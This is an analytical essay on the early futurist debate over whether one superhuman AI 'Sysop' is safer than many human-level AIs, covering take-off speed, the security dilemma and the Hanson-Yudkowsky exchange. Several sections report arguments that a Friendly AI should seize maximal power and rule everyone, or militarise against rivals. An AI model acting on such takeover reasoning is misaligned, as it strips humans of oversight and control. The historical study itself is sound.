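# Is a world of many human-level AIs safer than one superhuman AI? The early case for fast take-off and the debate since

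## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Since the late 1990s, people who think about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about how many powerful minds the world can safely hold. The dispute is easiest to follow as a choice between two futures. In the first, many states, firms and AIs share the Earth, and nobody is in charge overall. The AIs are about as capable as people. They keep accounts, run laboratories, negotiate contracts and design weapons, and every large power has enough of those weapons to do its neighbours terrible harm. In the second, a single AI is far more capable than any human, has more power than all the states combined, and decides what anyone may do to anyone else.

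Around 2001 a small group of writers came to think that one superhuman AI would be safer than many human-level AIs, even though a world of many looks more like the one people already know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length text from a non-profit then named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took its picture of the world of many AIs from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most of humanity lives as software inside self-governing computers, or "polises". Yudkowsky named the single AI the Sysop, a superhuman mind that acts as the operating system of the solar system and stops its inhabitants from coercing one another. He preferred the Sysop provided it was a Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably acts for the benefit of humans.

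### Why the choice looked near in 2001

Nobody in 2001 had built an AI with human-level ability, and the belief that one might come soon rested largely on projections of computing power. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made such a projection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He projected that computing power would keep growing steadily and concluded that machines or enhanced people would exceed human intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

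When Yudkowsky wrote, a single chip did about a billion (10⁹) operations a second, and the figure doubled every couple of years. IBM had announced a supercomputer for 2005 that would do 10¹⁵, and Yudkowsky's upper estimate for the human brain was around 10¹⁷. A hundredfold gap closes in fewer than seven doublings, so on those figures a supercomputer would match the brain in about 2018. Yudkowsky expected to need less computing power than that. In the preceding months he had cut his estimate for a human-equivalent mind by three or four orders of magnitude, as he explained in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a message to a mailing list. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a programme for building a self-improving AI, he set 2010 as the target date and called 2005 preferable. In *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought the singularity was most likely between 2008 and 2015, but it did not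 happen in those years.

Others were far less sure. John Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, gave a range of 20 to 140 years, depending on which expert one believed. Vinge himself described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, while a minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally supposed. If the minority was right, computers of the time were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and Vinge accepted that superhuman intelligence might then never come.

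Yudkowsky also called molecular nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI. This hoped-for ability to build objects atom by atom would allow factories that copy themselves in less than an hour. He thought a few simple precautions would prevent accidents with such machines, and worried much more about weapons that somebody built on purpose. In his view, a world that put off building AI would get these weapons anyway and would have to survive them with only human judgement.

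### The terms of the dispute

*Human-level AI* is an AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. For example, a firm could use the same program as a bookkeeper and a chemist, and it would do both jobs about as well as a good human employee. The early texts also use the terms "near-human" and "~human". Yudkowsky counted an AI as human-level even if it was somewhat better than people at some things and worse at others, as long as humans and the AI could deal with each other as equals in bargaining or conflict.

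A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field, for instance a machine that solves the open problems of physics, medicine and military strategy in a week. Vinge wrote that a mind might become superintelligent either by thinking as people do but much faster, or by thinking better. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would have a single human insight.

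*Take-off* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a *fast take-off*, this takes minutes to months, too short for anybody else to catch up or respond. For example, a laboratory's system might match its programmers on Monday and be far ahead of all human scientists by Friday. In a *gradual take-off*, it takes years, and the wider economy visibly speeds up along the way. For example, AIs might take over one trade after another as national output begins to double every few years. Early writers call the two kinds "hard" and "soft", though Yudkowsky defined a hard take-off more narrowly, as one that takes hours or days.

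The word *singleton* comes from *What is a Singleton?*, a short note by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom's concept also includes a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows. A *multipolar world* has several independent powers that persist, none of which can dictate to the rest. Europe in 1900, with its half-dozen great powers, was a small example.

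A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. A government would have one if its AI could disable every other country's missiles and power stations before any of them could respond. Such a lead might not produce a singleton, because its holder might decline to use it, and a singleton could also form by treaty without anyone having such a lead.

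The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to stop the attack. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker because, as Yudkowsky observed, no shield that existed when he wrote would withstand a direct hit. Good encryption favours the defender because scrambling a message takes very little computation, while unscrambling it without the key may be beyond every computer in the world. Yudkowsky left open which side would have the advantage once technology reached its physical limits.

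### The intelligence explosion

The case for a fast take-off starts from an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge adopted the argument but rejected this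 condition. He did not think such a machine would be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's argument gives a direction and no speed. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about the speed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, and Robin Hanson, an economist by outlook then working on health policy, picked out a model of Yudkowsky's as the nearest thing to a coherent case he had seen. Suppose computers as clever as people take over the work of making computers faster, and need two years of thinking to double the speed. Once they run twice as fast, the next two years of thinking take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

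2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *t* years the computers run 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as at the start. They are twice as fast after two years and four times as fast after three, and their speed grows without limit as the fourth year ends. Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date. Speed grows faster than that here because faster computers speed up the research that makes computers faster.

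Yudkowsky defended the model only as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast. He said nothing justified assuming that each doubling would always take the same amount of thought. He still believed the truth was more extreme, because the model leaves out machines that think better as well as faster, and he guessed that the whole transition would take between one hour and one year. Hanson objected to the feedback itself. If more thinking meant proportionally faster progress in hardware, he argued, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it had not. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that would keep growth exponential, but not why growth would become explosive. The disagreement is about whether each improvement helps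 enough with the next one to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Good's argument and the sum above both assume an answer, so neither can settle it.

### The security dilemma

The fear of a world with many armed powers comes from a separate idea in the study of war, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. It can arise between two neighbouring states even when neither wants to attack the other. One state builds missiles to deter invasion. Its neighbour can count the missiles but cannot inspect the motive, so it prepares for the worse possibility and builds missiles of its own. The first state now faces a new threat and orders more. Both have acted reasonably throughout, but they have spent a great deal and are in more danger than when they began.

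The severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance. A state can build walls without frightening anyone, but where the best protection is to strike first, every weapon a neighbour holds is a reason to act quickly. Bostrom noted that arms races are costly even when they don't lead to war. Vinge saw a similar trap in AI research. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a government which outlawed the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Governments do sometimes resist this kind of temptation, though. They have signed arms treaties, and some have kept them for decades.

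### How fast, and how many

How long the take-off lasts and how many powers are left afterwards are separate questions, though people often treat "fast" as meaning one winner and "gradual" as meaning many. A faster take-off does tend to leave fewer powers. If two laboratories are six months apart and the take-off lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If it lasts ten years, the same six months put the leader only a twentieth of the way ahead. But a fast take-off can still leave many powers, and a gradual one can leave a single winner. Writers of the period described futures of all four kinds.

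| | One power remains | Several powers remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast take-off** | One AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours or days and becomes the Sysop, the outcome Yudkowsky hoped for. | Several AIs make the jump, and each becomes the operating system of its own polis. Yudkowsky considered this and doubted that it would last. |
| **Gradual take-off** | AI improves over decades while states pool their authority, perhaps after a catastrophic war. Bostrom described this slow political route to a singleton. | AIs of about human ability take jobs in the existing economy and gain influence beside people, as in the "citizen AI" worlds that Yudkowsky discussed. |

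A fast take-off can leave several powers if several projects take off at nearly the same time, or if defence is so strong that even a superintelligence cannot break into its neighbour's territory. A gradual take-off can end in a single power through conquest, merger or general consent. In the 1998 exchange, Vinge called betting on the outcome foolish but, when asked to, ranked a mixed case first: a very hard take-off spread finely across a distributed system. He also suspected that the processes in such a system would merge and divide so freely that the idea of a separate self would break down, which might make the powers harder to count than the table suggests.

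### Three questions for every case

The case for preferring one superhuman AI to many human-level ones depends on the answers to three questions, which also apply to every later version of the argument.

*Does AI stay near human level for long?* If not, a world of many human-level AIs is temporary, and the lasting choice is between one superintelligence and several. Yudkowsky thought that in a hard take-off, near-human AIs would exist very briefly, if at all. Even without a sudden jump, he doubted this stage would occur, because he expected nanotechnology to produce computers ten thousand times as powerful as a brain, and a human-level program moved onto one would no longer be human-level. How long counts as "long" depends on what people need to do in that time, since negotiating a treaty takes years but shutting down a single machine may take a minute.

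*Does competition among many powers end badly?* The obvious danger is war, but one power could also pull ahead and conquer the rest. Even without war or conquest, people could lose control of their affairs if competition forced every state and firm to hand more and more decisions to machines. Each danger needs separate evidence. For example, a good record of avoiding nuclear war would be weak evidence about whether people can keep control of an economy that AIs run.

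*Would one superhuman agent be safer?* Someone may expect rival powers to fight and still think them less dangerous than a single ruler whose aims nobody knows how to check. Yudkowsky preferred the Sysop, but he assumed that its builders had already solved the problem of checking its aims. The single power could also be a human government. Bostrom counted a democratic world republic as a singleton, so someone could want one authority at the top and still want humans to run it.

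## The 2001 argument that many civilisations would not stay safe

Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop fills only a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI* and begins with a complaint about the plot of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, a polis is a computer a few metres across that holds trillions of people or more. Most of human space belongs to a Coalition of Polises, each with its own operating system, while a few biological humans remain on Earth. None of the characters is superintelligent; they run on about as much computing power as a human brain and think much as humans do. The book therefore describes many civilisations of roughly human-level minds. They all live in peace, and Yudkowsky objected that Egan never explains why. Egan seems to assume that peace follows once everyone is free, immortal and rich.

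Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a world of many civilisations would not stay safe, because one aggressor can start a war even if nobody else wants one. He added that weapons had improved considerably faster than defences during the twentieth century. If that continued, the safety of every civilisation would depend on the intentions of the most hostile one.

Since defence might eventually win, he also considered a world in which nothing can break a polis's defences. He thought this would be worse, because a ruling class somewhere could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and the polis's defences would keep out anyone who tried to help. He called this the "hell polis" problem.

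Yudkowsky did not discuss the wide range of possibilities between these two cases. If breaking into a polis took fifty times the defender's resources, no polis could conquer an equal, but sixty acting together could free the prisoners of one. The rescuers would still have to find out what was happening inside and agree to commit the resources, which states often fail to do. But neither war nor permanent torture would be inevitable.

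### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky's next objection was that such a coalition could hardly arise from the present world. He imagined many groups each building a seed AI, an AI designed to rewrite and improve its own program. As each one passes human level, it becomes the operating system of a new polis, run on its makers' idea of Friendliness, and people move to whichever they like. He compared the results to a deck of cards in which most cards are good AIs and an occasional one is an evil AI that keeps to itself. Eventually somebody turns over an evil AI that attacks, and the deck ends there because it takes everyone in the solar system who is not already behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence.

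The cards in this image are superintelligences, so it does not show that armed civilisations of human-level minds would go to war. For those civilisations, Yudkowsky offered only the point about one aggressor and the record of twentieth-century weapons. He also made an important exception. If defences can be impregnable, the good AIs that arrived before the aggressor survive along with their inhabitants, and the victims are people who had not yet found a protector. The aggressor takes everything only if attack beats defence, but in that case the older AIs could also destroy a newcomer while it was still small, provided they noticed it and acted together.

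Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to research projects. He imagined computing power so plentiful that a laboratory could breed an AI by brute trial and error. Making the AI Friendly would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped this work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

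Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, put the case more bluntly in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), a post to the Extropians mailing list. He wrote that a single "Blight", named after a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels, could wipe everyone out. He expected the threat to grow as people became more than human, and asked what the stable state could be, if not a Sysop or total death. His question is about lasting safety, because a world of many powers would have to keep surviving year after year.

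### What the Sysop would do, and who would decide

The Sysop would solve both problems by running underneath everybody's computers. Communities could still live under their own rules, which would run on top of the Sysop as "skins". A person could do whatever he liked with the matter he owned, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, for instance, would fail. So would an attempt to create a conscious being in order to abuse it. Yudkowsky imagined that after a hard take-off each of the six billion people then alive would receive an equal share of the solar system and could choose to become software or stay on Earth.

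Such a plan puts all power in one place, which people have good reason to fear. Yudkowsky answered that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did so. An AI has no such ancestry, and he saw no reason for the habit to appear in its code by itself. He concluded that a Friendly AI should reach superintelligence and acquire the greatest material power available as fast as it could. He added that this held only if humans alone are corruptible by power.

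He attached conditions to the Sysop as well. In his plan the programmers do not choose between a Sysop and a coalition of polises. The choice falls to what he called the Transition Guide, the first Friendly AI well above human level, which would look at the facts and pick whatever served people best. He listed claims that would make it pick many independent civilisations:

- The deck-of-cards and hell-polis problems do not exist, or a Sysop would not help with them.
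- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule.
- The frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.

He treated all of these as factual questions, though the last two plainly involve values too, and he did not try to refute them one by one. He was sure that one mind would come first, but the list shows he was less sure that one mind should rule afterwards. In a message that Samantha Atkins quoted in September 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that one group creates one mind and one mind creates the Singularity. He called this a result of how technology and intelligence develop, which no policy could change. He thought voting and laws suit recurring situations, and this one would happen only once.

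### Human-level AI as a passing stage

Yudkowsky did not think human-level AIs were dangerous in themselves, and he expected Friendly ones to do a lot of good in ordinary jobs. A Friendly AI in a nanotechnology laboratory would gladly work on defences against runaway machines and refuse to design weapons. Others would make political debate less biased, and people might hand over to them decisions that humans kept getting wrong through self-interest. Even without a Sysop, he wrote, reliable nonhuman altruists would calm the world considerably. He was conceding that a world of many powers could become safer without anyone ruling it.

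He withdraws most of this argument in a footnote. He did not expect the near-human stage to survive the arrival of nanocomputers, and was working out the scenario only because others kept proposing worlds of "citizen AIs". In early 1999, a contributor to the Extropians list had set out the conditions for human-level AI to become superhuman quickly, in *RE: Paths to Uploading*. People must be able to write a program that writes software as well as they do. By the time they succeed, hardware much faster than the human mind must exist, and nobody may have enhanced human intelligence very far. Minds far above the human level must be possible. Doubling intelligence might take a hundred times the computing speed, but the requirement must not grow explosively. The contributor called a rapid rise to superhuman AI a serious possibility, though not the most likely one.

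Anders Sandberg, then a frequent writer on futurist lists, pointed out in *Re: Is this safe/prudent?* (2003) that self-improvement might begin and then level off, leaving AIs far from omnipotent. If he was right, or if any of the 1999 conditions failed, AIs might stay near human level for decades. The footnote would then be wrong, and only the point about one aggressor would remain.

### Is a group of minds more trustworthy than one?

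Readers kept asking Yudkowsky whether a community of AIs would be more efficient or more trustworthy than a single AI. He thought they were generalising from humans, who work in groups because their brains are all about the same size and cannot share memories or neurons. Even so, nobody takes a job from one person and gives it to ten chimpanzees. Nobody has built a bigger human either, so we cannot tell from experience whether ten small minds would use the same computing power better than one large mind.

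He gave a similar answer about trust. Groups of people are often more reliable than individuals because individuals rationalise their own mistakes, and an outsider is harder to fool. People's selfish aims also differ, so a group shares fewer of them. An AI with no selfish aims and no habit of rationalising would be no more reliable in a group. He wrote that if one AI could not do something, two AIs could not do it either. A May 2004 message on the SL4 mailing list, *Re: One or more AIs??*, argued similarly that getting a system to work out what is moral is equally hard whether one calls it one mind or many.

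This argument is persuasive if a builder knows how to make a trustworthy AI, but weaker if the builder is unsure of having succeeded. If two teams each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving a fatal flaw in their AI, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both AIs are flawed is 1 per cent. A second AI is then worth having, provided a sound AI can stop a flawed one, which again depends on the balance of attack and defence.

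Yudkowsky responded more carefully to readers who wanted the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, or a community of them, because people at least know what humans are like. He argued that by then a Friendly AI ought to be blatantly more trustworthy than any human or group of humans. He proposed to show this with "wisdom tournaments", in which programmers take a version of the AI, switch off half its mind, feed it false information, plant bugs and moral biases, and check whether it still makes the right decisions.

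He could also imagine releasing an AI that was less thoroughly proven. His rule was that builders should go ahead once the extra risk of using today's AI, rather than waiting for an upload or a better AI, was small compared with the risk that military nanotechnology, biological warfare or an unFriendly AI would destroy the planet first. The amount of testing needed therefore depended on how dangerous the outside world was, and in 2001 the main reason to think it very dangerous was nanotechnology.

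### Why self-copying factories reward the first strike

K. Eric Drexler had made the idea popular in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. In it, he warned that a state with assemblers could multiply its weapons very quickly. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud argued that this speed would make military rivalry unstable. One contributor to the Extropians list in 1999 expected almost everything Drexler had described to arrive within a year of the first assembler.

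The faster production doubles, the larger the lead a head start gives. Suppose two rival states can each build a factory that copies itself every hour, and one state starts a day earlier. When the second state has its first factory, the leader has 2²⁴, or about 17 million. With ordinary industry that doubles every ten years, a day's head start would put the leader only about 0.02 per cent ahead.

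But the leader's advantage is temporary. Both states eventually run out of raw materials, energy or room, and may then be about equal. The leader can win easily on the second day but perhaps not at all a month later, so even a cautious government has a reason to strike while it can. The follower, knowing this, has its best chance if it attacks with its existing weapons before the leader's first factory starts copying itself. That threat gives the leader another reason to hurry or to hide the work. The two states are in a security dilemma with no time to reconsider.

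Arms control becomes harder for the same reason. An inspector who counts missiles on Monday can estimate Friday's number only if missiles take a long time to build. If a hidden factory the size of a suitcase can fill a warehouse with weapons overnight, the inspector has to find every factory and the people who know how to make one. Yudkowsky wrote in a March 2000 message that mutually assured destruction would not work for nanotechnology, let alone for superintelligent minds, but he gave no reasons there.

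This argument depends on a machine that nobody has built. If the technology arrives instead in small steps that rivals can copy, a project that is a day ahead will stay only about a day ahead. The danger may also call for a different remedy. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied how to manage the technology, shared the worry about a race and concluded, according to Sandberg, that the world needed a single international project to get there first. The project would hold a benign monopoly, run by people rather than an AI, and would give nearly everyone restricted factories so that nobody needed to start a rival project. Yudkowsky preferred to start with AI because he thought safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI.

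Interest in assemblers faded, but the idea that rivalry makes an AI arm itself persisted. Turchin and Denkenberger later argued that almost any advanced AI with potential rivals has a reason to militarise, either to fight them or to bargain from strength.

### The argument in numbers

Nobody has measured the quantities in this argument, so any numbers are only illustrative. In March 2000, Yudkowsky imagined a thousand people who each wanted to become a superintelligence. They probably could not all do so at the same moment, so they would fight it out in space, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. A trusted Sysop, he suggested, might have a 30 per cent chance of working. Elsewhere in the same exchange he admitted that he had made up the 30 per cent figure, but said he would defend a range from 10 to 70 per cent.

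These two percentages measure different things. The 0.1 per cent is one contestant's chance of winning. It doesn't measure how the world would fare under the winner, who might be kind. It also applies only if the contestants fight until one is left, and they would all do better if they agreed to divide up the solar system.

For the deck of cards, the relevant number is the chance of at least one aggressor. If each new power has a 1 per cent chance of being one, and the chances are independent, then with 100 powers it is

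1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The chance of at least one bad actor is just under 10 per cent with ten powers and nearly 100 per cent with a thousand. A world with many powers is therefore likely to contain a bad actor even if such actors are rare.

The argument depends largely on each AI's chance of becoming aggressive being independent of the others'. Suppose every builder copies the same design, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the design makes an AI aggressive. Then either all the powers are aggressors or none is, and the risk of having any aggressor stays at 1 per cent however many powers there are. In an intermediate case, there is a 50 per cent chance that no AI is ever aggressive and a 50 per cent chance that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being so. The average chance per power is still 1 per cent, but the risk with 100 powers is about 43 per cent, lower than if all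 the chances were independent.

The number of bad AIs needed to ruin the world matters even more. If each AI has a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly, building one and letting it rule carries a 30 per cent risk. With eleven independent AIs, the chance that at least one is bad is 98 per cent. If one bad AI is enough for disaster, a single AI is therefore far safer, and it would still be safer for any chance of a bad AI between zero and one. But if disaster takes a majority, because six sound AIs can hold off five bad ones, the risk from eleven is about 8 per cent, well below the risk from one.

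Yudkowsky assumed that no coalition would stop the aggressor. He might have said that a coalition able to stop every aggressor, everywhere and for ever, would in effect be a Sysop. It could also count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition if its members acted as a single authority. But most coalitions are much looser than that, and an alliance may only need to be strong enough to make an attack not worth the risk.

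The other comparison is between a one-off risk and a yearly one. Suppose that launching a single superhuman AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe but makes the world safe for good if it goes well, while a world of many powers runs a 0.2 per cent risk every year. The world of many powers is much safer at first, with an accumulated risk of about 10 per cent after fifty years. That risk reaches 30 per cent after about 178 years, since 0.998¹⁷⁸ ≈ 0.70, and keeps rising. With Yudkowsky's range of 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop's success, the two risks become equal after somewhere between 178 and about 1,150 years. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could accept all these numbers and still choose many powers.

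Whether the crossing comes at all depends on what happens to the yearly hazard. Here are three possibilities beside the single AI:

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, with a one-off risk of 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Many powers, hazard fixed at 0.2% a year | 82% | 14% | 0% |
| Many powers, hazard starts at 1% a year and decays exponentially with a 30-year time constant | 75% | 74% | 74% |
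| Many powers, hazard starts at 1% a year and falls to a half after 30 years, a third after 60, a quarter after 90 | 64% | 35% | 0% |

In the third row the hazard starts five times as high as in the second, yet the world has a 74 per cent chance of surviving for ever, because the yearly risks shrink so fast that they add up to only 0.3 (e⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.74). In the last row the hazard also falls, but so slowly that the total grows without limit. The claim that many powers must eventually destroy themselves therefore holds only if the hazard does not fall quickly.

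Yudkowsky had reason to expect the hazard to stay high, or even rise, because each increase in computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI, while he saw no sign that it made Friendliness any easier. He expected AI to come within reach of governments that ignored any ban, then of smaller factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement. Rivals could reduce the hazard by learning from near misses, building better defences and finding ways to watch one another. But it would have to keep falling, which is hard to arrange while anyone can still build another AI.

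The table's assumptions about the single AI are also generous. It counts the risk only once, which assumes that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will keep its aims for ever. The size of that risk is also doubtful. *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, an SL4 message of January 2004, argued that nobody could work out that a carelessly built program had a 1 per cent chance of being Friendly, even to within a factor of ten, because the calculation would take far more skill than building a program with a 99.99 per cent chance. If so, nobody in 2001 could say whether the first row should read 70 per cent or 7 per cent.

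### Replies of the time

Yudkowsky's opponent in the exchange of March 2000 preferred the fight with other uploads. He wrote that a person can outwit other uploads, or understand them and make deals with them, but that no mere human can do this with a superhuman AI. A world of uploads would therefore leave a person with more real control. He also thought it wise to put as much distance and as many defences as possible between oneself and a potential enemy, which is difficult if the enemy runs the computer one lives in. Yudkowsky urged him to think of the Sysop as an operating system and not an enemy, but he replied that he knew from using Windows 95 that an operating system could be both.

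This reply has some force, because making a deal with near-equals takes less trust than accepting a ruler, but it holds only while the parties stay near-equals. Yudkowsky expected that the first upload to improve itself would leave the rest behind. He told another member of the list that he would not trust a person in that position either, since he could not read a person's source code.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised the argument on different grounds. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) charged the institute with ignoring the political process. Later that month he laid out three possible policies: ban AI, allow it without regulation, or regulate it. Like Yudkowsky, he thought a ban was technically impossible. But Hibbard put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, because rich and powerful institutions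 would have selfish reasons to cut corners.

Hibbard's plan relied on having time to act. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the jump to superintelligence to take years or decades more, because a machine would need long experience to learn good judgement. He thought the public would see it coming, become alarmed and demand action. He could imagine a government project for safe AI then starting on the scale of the Manhattan Project, in a country with an economy of $10 trillion and a defence budget of $400 billion. Outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them down. He would use safe AIs, designed independently by other teams, to check AIs too complicated for human inspectors.

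Yudkowsky answered that Congress is dangerous because it cannot understand how little it knows. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had already predicted that politicians would pass whichever rules sounded most absolute, such as laws that no AI could override, and that these would not work. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers having the most advanced projects. In *SIAI critique*, his page on the exchange, Hibbard complained of contempt for the democratic process, and the complaint has some merit. But his own plan has the kind of gap that the deck-of-cards argument would predict, because some countries might not regulate AI. Hibbard called this "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would be richer, more numerous and more cooperative by then.

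Hibbard's government project would also build the AI that matters most, so he was not defending a world of many powers. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how long this would take and who should supervise it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought their main disagreement was about the speed of take-off, and he expected an intermediate "semi-hard takeoff".

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described two strong options for humanity. The "AI Buddha" is an AI that people allow to improve itself until it becomes vastly superintelligent, guided by a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. The "AI Big Brother" is a dictator that aims mainly at stability, keeping the peace and preventing humans from creating dangerously advanced technology.

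The Sysop combines features of Big Brother and the Buddha, since it polices everyone and is superintelligent. Goertzel treated the two as separate options, neither of which is a balance among independent powers. Big Brother protects people by holding them back. The Buddha gives humans no guarantee, because choice is only one of its three aims, and when two beings want incompatible things it sides with the one whose choice brings more happiness and growth to the universe. Goertzel admitted that without the aim of choice, the human race would probably not continue. He leaned towards the Buddha but wanted much more research with primitive AIs before anyone decided.

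Sandberg's analysis raises what may be the most awkward objection to the whole approach. If an AI can improve itself rapidly, whoever builds one first wins, and he wrote that this promotes arms races. People who believe that one Sysop is coming have a strong reason to make sure it is theirs. Fear of a world with many armed powers after take-off could therefore start a race among many powers beforehand, leaving less time for the wisdom tournaments. Sandberg also expected governments that took the idea seriously to treat private AI research like homemade bioweapons and send marines to kick in the doors. If amateurs could build a seed AI, anyone who believed in the idea would therefore do better to keep quiet, and he suspected that some people were already working in secret.

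### The restatement of 2008

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The chapter drops the polises and the Sysop and makes a more general claim that civilisation is in an unstable state. He compared the intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls faster the further it leans. He also considered extinction a stable state, because a dead planet stays dead. A civilisation that drifts for long enough should therefore end in either an intelligence explosion or extinction. He conceded that the reasoning has holes, since minds have motives and do not drift blindly, but he suspected that in practice humanity would either become smarter or die out.

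The concession matters because a civilisation that can steer may also be able to reduce its yearly hazard fast enough to survive. Yudkowsky doubted steering because of the kind of cooperation it requires. A *unanimous* strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses to go along, and he thought permanently halting a technology would require such a strategy. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries, and may work if there are decades to organise them. A *local* strategy needs only one group with enough talent, will and money to finish a particular task. He classed slowing a dangerous technology as majoritarian and speeding up a good one as local. In 2001 Yudkowsky had already recommended "selective support" for Friendly AI, arguing that it brings benefits before anyone has won political power.

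These categories explain why he kept returning to the idea of a single project. A promise by every future AI builder to make only peaceful AIs is a unanimous strategy, and the deck of cards illustrates how it fails. Hibbard's regulation is majoritarian, so it needs a take-off slow enough for voters and legislators to act. A Friendly AI project is local, and a few people could start one at once. But it protects everyone else only if the first success gives one AI a lead that nobody can close, and in late 2008 Robin Hanson disputed that a single project could get so far ahead.

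## Hanson against Yudkowsky on one fast project or an economy of many minds

Hanson and Yudkowsky had by then been arguing for ten years. In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the Extropians list to examine Vinge's specific claim that superhuman minds would bring very fast change. He gave up after concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of change but didn't want to defend them.

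In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson wrote that progress in AI depended on "lots of little insights" that take years of reading and experience to gather. Yudkowsky expected a few big ones. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if machines found the little insights at an astronomical rate. Hanson wanted a reason to expect such a rate, which he doubted because of economic history. Growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and it had hardly changed in the past century although computers had become vastly faster. Hal Finney suggested that ideas might soon leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that they already did, and that the pace at which people absorb changes had long held growth back.

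Damien Sullivan went further and argued that superhuman intelligence already existed in markets and companies. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, given a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a brain. With a good part of the 1998 internet instead, he thought it might take ten. He never got a project on that scale, so his claim was never tested.

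### The tool company that takes over the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their longer debate in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local leap in which one AI far surpasses everything else.

Hanson, by now an economist at George Mason University, began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make better tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

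The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

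Hanson then listed what makes a competitor's lead grow or shrink. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one win makes the next easier, or when somebody can easily seize and defend a valuable resource. They shrink when competitors copy each other, share standards, need each other's products or own shares in one another. The first living things on Earth seem to have wiped out every rival form of life, while the first farmers and factory owners gained far smaller leads. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily between people than between species.

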